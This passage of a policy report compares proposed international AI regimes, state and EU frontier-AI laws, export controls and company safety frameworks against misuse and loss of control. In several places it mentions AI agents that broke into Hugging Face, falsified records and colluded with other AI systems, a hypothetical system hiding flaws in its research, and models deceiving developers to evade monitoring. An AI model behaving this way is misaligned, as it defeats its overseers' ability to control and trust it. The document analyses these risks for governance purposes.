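The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the standards. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not certified. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that could no longer buy new ones would fall behind without members having to threaten it. A small group of members could make this work because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. By comparison, each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

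The fourth is a US-led joint project in which allied governments and companies would share the cost of the largest training runs. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which became notorious for delays and overspending.

The Secure Chips Agreement links the two dangers more directly than the other designs do. A country would lose its chip supply if it failed to regulate its own frontier developers, and could get it back by changing its rules. Ordinary export controls deny chips to a country because of who its government is.

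Belfield also compares the joint allied project with a national project and with projects run by private companies. He ranks a national project best for security against theft, because a government can impose strict checks on staff and buildings, but worst for the risk that whoever runs the AI will abuse it, for example to weaken democracy at home. He ranks the allied project first for safety and for resistance to abuse, because several governments would have to agree on decisions, but last for feasibility. The ranking is Belfield's own judgement, as Barnett and Scher's table is theirs, but it illustrates that the measures that best keep outsiders away often also give insiders the most freedom.

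The main gap in the regime is China. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because of espionage and the military value of AI. He expects that the agency would also probably consist of American allies. The regime would then bind Western developers, while Chinese companies kept training powerful models with whatever chips they could make or smuggle. Belfield answers that export controls exist with or without his proposal, and that his version would at least offer China a way to end them.

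The design also does little about AI models that are already dangerous. It covers the largest training runs, and Belfield admits that it would make much less sense if better methods let small groups build powerful systems without such runs. It would also be slow if it developed at the pace of the IAEA, one of the institutions it is modelled on, which took about thirteen years after its founding to agree on its standard terms for inspections.

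### How biology and nuclear power divide the work

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have also had to guard against both accidents and malice, and they have usually written separate rules for each. Laboratories that study dangerous germs, for example, distinguish biosafety, which uses sealed cabinets, filtered air and protective clothing to protect people from the germs, from biosecurity, which uses locks, inventories and background checks to prevent theft and misuse.

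The rules overlap, since a locked door keeps out both careless visitors and thieves, but they can also conflict. A sign that lists the germs in a room, for example, helps thieves as well as firefighters.

Both sets of rules work only if they apply to everyone who handles the germs. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The plant was built for deliberate harm, but the deaths were accidental, and no outside inspector could have prevented them because the Soviet Union denied that such work was taking place. In 2001 anthrax sent through the American post killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist authorized to work at a US Army laboratory.

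Nuclear power has safety rules to prevent reactor accidents, security rules to stop thieves and saboteurs, and safeguards, which are inspections to check whether a government is secretly turning its civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each requires a different relationship between inspectors and the people they inspect. A reactor's operator wants to avoid a meltdown, so a safety inspector can encourage staff to report mistakes, but a safeguards inspector has to allow for the possibility that the host government is lying.

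Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually borrow from the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which mostly bind countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that similarly exempted the leading powers would inspect other countries but not the developers most likely to lose control of a system.

Nuclear safety is a better precedent for binding the leaders. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The United States accepts permanent inspection of a dangerous industry in which it is a world leader, as long as the inspectors are its own and the industry is civilian. AI regulators could also start by placing resident inspectors at the largest developers to check for misaligned systems and poorly protected model weights. Other governments would still want proof that the inspectors were strict, and military projects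 might stay off limits.

Even when all three sets of nuclear rules work, they do not prevent a government that legally owns nuclear weapons from using them. Similarly, an AI regime could prevent accidents, thefts and secret programmes and still leave the leaders free to use their AI systems against everyone else.

### The designs compared

The table judges each design as if governments had carried it out in full, which would be hard for all of them.

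| Design | Accident at a leading developer | Misuse by individuals | Rogue state | Abuse by the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt, with limits on the spread of models | Strong if the limit comes before dangerous systems | Partial: stops new abilities but cannot recall published models | Strong against small states, weak against nuclear powers | Partial: caps the power of their AI, but the strongest members control enforcement |
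| International monopoly | Partial: ends the race, but everyone depends on one project's judgement | Partial: guards the newest models only | Strong if the monopoly controls the supply of chips | Weak unless several powers can block its decisions |
| Sabotage threats plus denial | Weak: deters open gambles, misses mistakes nobody has noticed | Partial: depends on how long denial lasts | Strong against states that depend on imported chips | Partial: deters attempts to dominate other countries, not coups at home |
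| Four institutions | Partial: tests and inspections, but training continues | Partial: protects new models, not those already published | Strong against importers of chips, weak against China | Partial: allied governments check one another, but outsiders have no vote |

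## Do present laws and company rules cover both dangers?

No government has adopted any of these international designs. For now, protection comes from a few laws that regulate leading developers, from export controls, and from rules that AI companies write for themselves. The laws in California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's AI Act cover both loss of control and misuse, but only the EU act lets officials take a model off the market.

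### What the state laws count as a catastrophe

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

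The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. In the text of SB 53 that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

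- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition covers both misuse, such as helping someone make a weapon, and loss of control, such as an AI evading its developer's control. The clause on cyberattacks covers an agent that attacks by itself, whether a criminal launched it or it malfunctioned, but seems to leave out attacks that people supervise. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved the main steps of their break-ins, so a company could argue that a similar campaign would fall outside the definition even if it caused a billion dollars in damage. A court might disagree, because the legislature mentioned "both malicious uses and malfunctions"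 in its stated reasons for the law and listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers.

### Disclosure without a power to stop

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

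This duty nearly fits the careful company's situation because it applies before there are any customers. But the company does the assessment itself, so if it cannot tell that its system is misaligned, it will submit a reassuring summary.

The state does not judge whether a framework is good enough. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote of an earlier draft that it did not prescribe "any particular standards". A company could therefore comply by promising little and keeping its promise. If it broke its promise, it could pay up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law does not let the state halt training or block a release.

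The incident-reporting rules require a developer to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. The legislature narrowed the bill this way before passing it, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By the time a theft leads to an injury, the thief may have passed the weights on to others.

Under SB 53, only one kind of reportable incident works as an early warning. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on this clause. Some agents did falsify their records, but lawyers could dispute whether they were trying to deceive OpenAI or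 just a test scorer.

California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If the state wins, every developer will have a stronger reason to be careful with its internal tests. But this kind of lawsuit can be brought only after something has gone wrong.

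### What New York and Illinois add

New York's law, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It creates an office to oversee developers, which can require further kinds of reports. It also bars large developers from developing or running a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the law gives the office no grounds for refusing a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

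The final version of the New York bill dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier versions included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, emphasises that the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. An audit could therefore catch a company that skipped a promised test for misalignment or left its model weights poorly guarded, but not one whose tests were too easy.

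Supporters see this modesty as a strength. The law firm Akerman calls the Illinois law "intentionally modest" and argues that it concerns risks few people would want to leave unregulated. The votes support that view, since the bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Critics think lawmakers gave up too much. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out who was breaking the law.

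Whistleblowers matter more for misalignment than for misuse, because outsiders rarely see what happens inside a company. But the special protections in California and Illinois cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

### The European Union

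The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Its safety chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires signatories to assess four risks for every such model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

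These definitions are broader than the American ones. The cyberattack risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so an attack that people supervise counts. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies must also consider warning signs such as a tendency to collude with other AI systems, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

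Beyond disclosure, the code lets a company continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and "use" includes the company's own use. Under this rule the careful company would have had to stop using its system for research once it judged the danger too high. But the company itself defines the levels of risk, adds a safety margin and explains to the EU's AI Office why the result is acceptable. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

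Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act. It can demand access to models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion. *Article 93* (European Commission) also lets officials have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

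Recalling a model would cut off European customers who were misusing a company's online service, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded. It also would not by itself stop an American company from using the model in its own offices. The full assessment and the detailed report to the AI Office are due before a model goes on the market. The unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack might never have reached that stage.

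Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the office's safety unit. The office prefers to begin with informal discussions, and the European Commission describes its enforcement powers as something to use when those are not enough.

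| | California | New York | Illinois | EU law and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons; cyberattacks without human oversight | Same | Same | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation |
| Loss of control | Yes, if it could cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Yes |
| Use inside the company | Regular confidential summaries | Same | Same | Company must stop if it finds the risk unacceptable |
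| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Independent evaluators and the AI Office |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Controls aimed at outsiders

Measures to deny AI to outsiders come mainly from national governments. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some people evade the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Even without smuggling, the controls would not limit what American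 companies train.

Export controls, however, can be powerful. When the US government imposed them on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both models worldwide, which no state law could have forced it to do. The government thus showed that it can interrupt the use of a leading model within days, but it acted to prevent misuse and did not need to determine whether the models were misaligned.

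China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but the draft would do little to block the terrorist group's easiest route, downloading a model that a Chinese company has published. Because the draft covers only exports, it would not limit the systems that Chinese companies build for use in China.

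In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Their proposals might protect a power station from a compromised model, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading an open model, and better American ones would give the criminal more to choose from.

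### What company frameworks measure

Leading companies had published safety frameworks before any law required them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's review of 12 such policies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight gave conditions for halting its development.

The main companies' frameworks concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that automate AI research. The first two are forms of misuse. Automated research could make many dangers worse, including loss of control and the concentration of power, so the frameworks address misalignment partly by using the speed at which AI might improve itself as a proxy.

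The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind bases its own on how much additional harm would follow, so the same model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Two months later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, so companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. But a company under pressure from rivals could decide to do only what is required.

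Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. For misuse, they would calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. They would then compare the totals with and without AI.

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million a year, an increase of $200 million due to the model.

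An attack's success rate can rise quickly because several stages must all work. If each of five stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Raising each stage to 90% raises the total to 59%.

The method also multiplies the harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service, less than 1 for a service open only to approved customers, and possibly more than 1 for an open-weight model. With factors of 0.2 and 3, the $200 million in the example would become $40 million for approved customers and $600 million for open weights. A regulator could then permit one kind of release and forbid another.

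The method's weakness is its numbers. The paper takes $500 billion a year as the worldwide cost of cybercrime, but the estimate behind it ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its other inputs, including the exposure factors, are illustrative guesses made for the paper. The paper reports too little evidence to set any threshold for biological weapons, so the method is furthest from working for the kind of misuse that could kill the most people.

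For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure the rate of AI progress, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model has broken it. They do not try to estimate harm, since there is no particular attack to model. They think this trend-based threshold is ready to use and fits the language of all three companies.

With this, a regulator could see when AI systems had begun to speed up their own development, which would be a good time to look harder for misalignment. It would not show whether a system was misaligned, because the careful company's system could hide flaws in its research while progress continued at the normal rate. The exposure factor has a similar limit. A company can reduce the expected harm from misuse almost to nothing by keeping a model to itself, but the careful company lost control of a system it had never released.

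### Proposals to join the two

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would set hazard levels for mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and so cover both dangers in one scheme. The levels for loss of control would probably be the hardest to apply, because a model's goals are harder to test than its skills.

Another approach is to require permission in advance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine requiring an American agency's approval to train an advanced model, publish its weights, or give customers access to it. They compare this with the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They also consider treating some AI research as secret. Both policies are meant to prevent misaligned superintelligence as well as misuse.

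American law makes these policies difficult but not impossible. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a licensing system, because the constitutional protection of free speech likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Congress would have to pass a new law first, since courts are unlikely to let an agency claim so much power under an existing one. Even then, an agency's normal procedures might be too slow to keep up with AI. A ban on publishing research would be harder to defend, because it is presumed unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government would have to persuade a judge that misaligned AI was such a threat before any disaster had happened.

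The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that it would make existing systems illegal. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address one of the most likely routes to a loss of control, but it would not cover a model that was very good at biology but bad at AI research.

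### The gaps that remain

In the United States, the most important gap is that nobody has clear legal authority to stop a model because it may be misaligned. The case for waiting is that regulators do not yet know what to require and will learn from public reports and incident records. SB 53's stated purposes include improving evidence and transparency and balancing AI's benefits against its risks. Mark and Scher reply that learning from disasters works only if people survive them and can recover. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but Mark and Scher doubt that a society could adapt similarly after losing control of a system more intelligent than humans.

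These laws also leave a gap for older and smaller models, because each sets a threshold of computing power. If the computation needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, as the MIRI team assume, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Its developer would then have none of these duties, though the model would be as useful to a terrorist as before.

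Lawmakers left this gap on purpose. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day need their own law. The people who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter expect hundreds of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and want the rules to apply only to the 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced ones. Their reasoning suits misalignment better than misuse, which Toner treats as a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability.

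The state laws also leave out much of what governments might do. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state has little power over the federal government, but these exclusions could leave a military project that lost control of its system outside the rules. A leader who used AI to take power might also fall outside the definition, since a coup that killed fewer than 50 people and damaged little property would not count as a catastrophe. The EU code gives the concentration of power as an example of a risk that companies should consider, but does not include it among the four that they must always assess.
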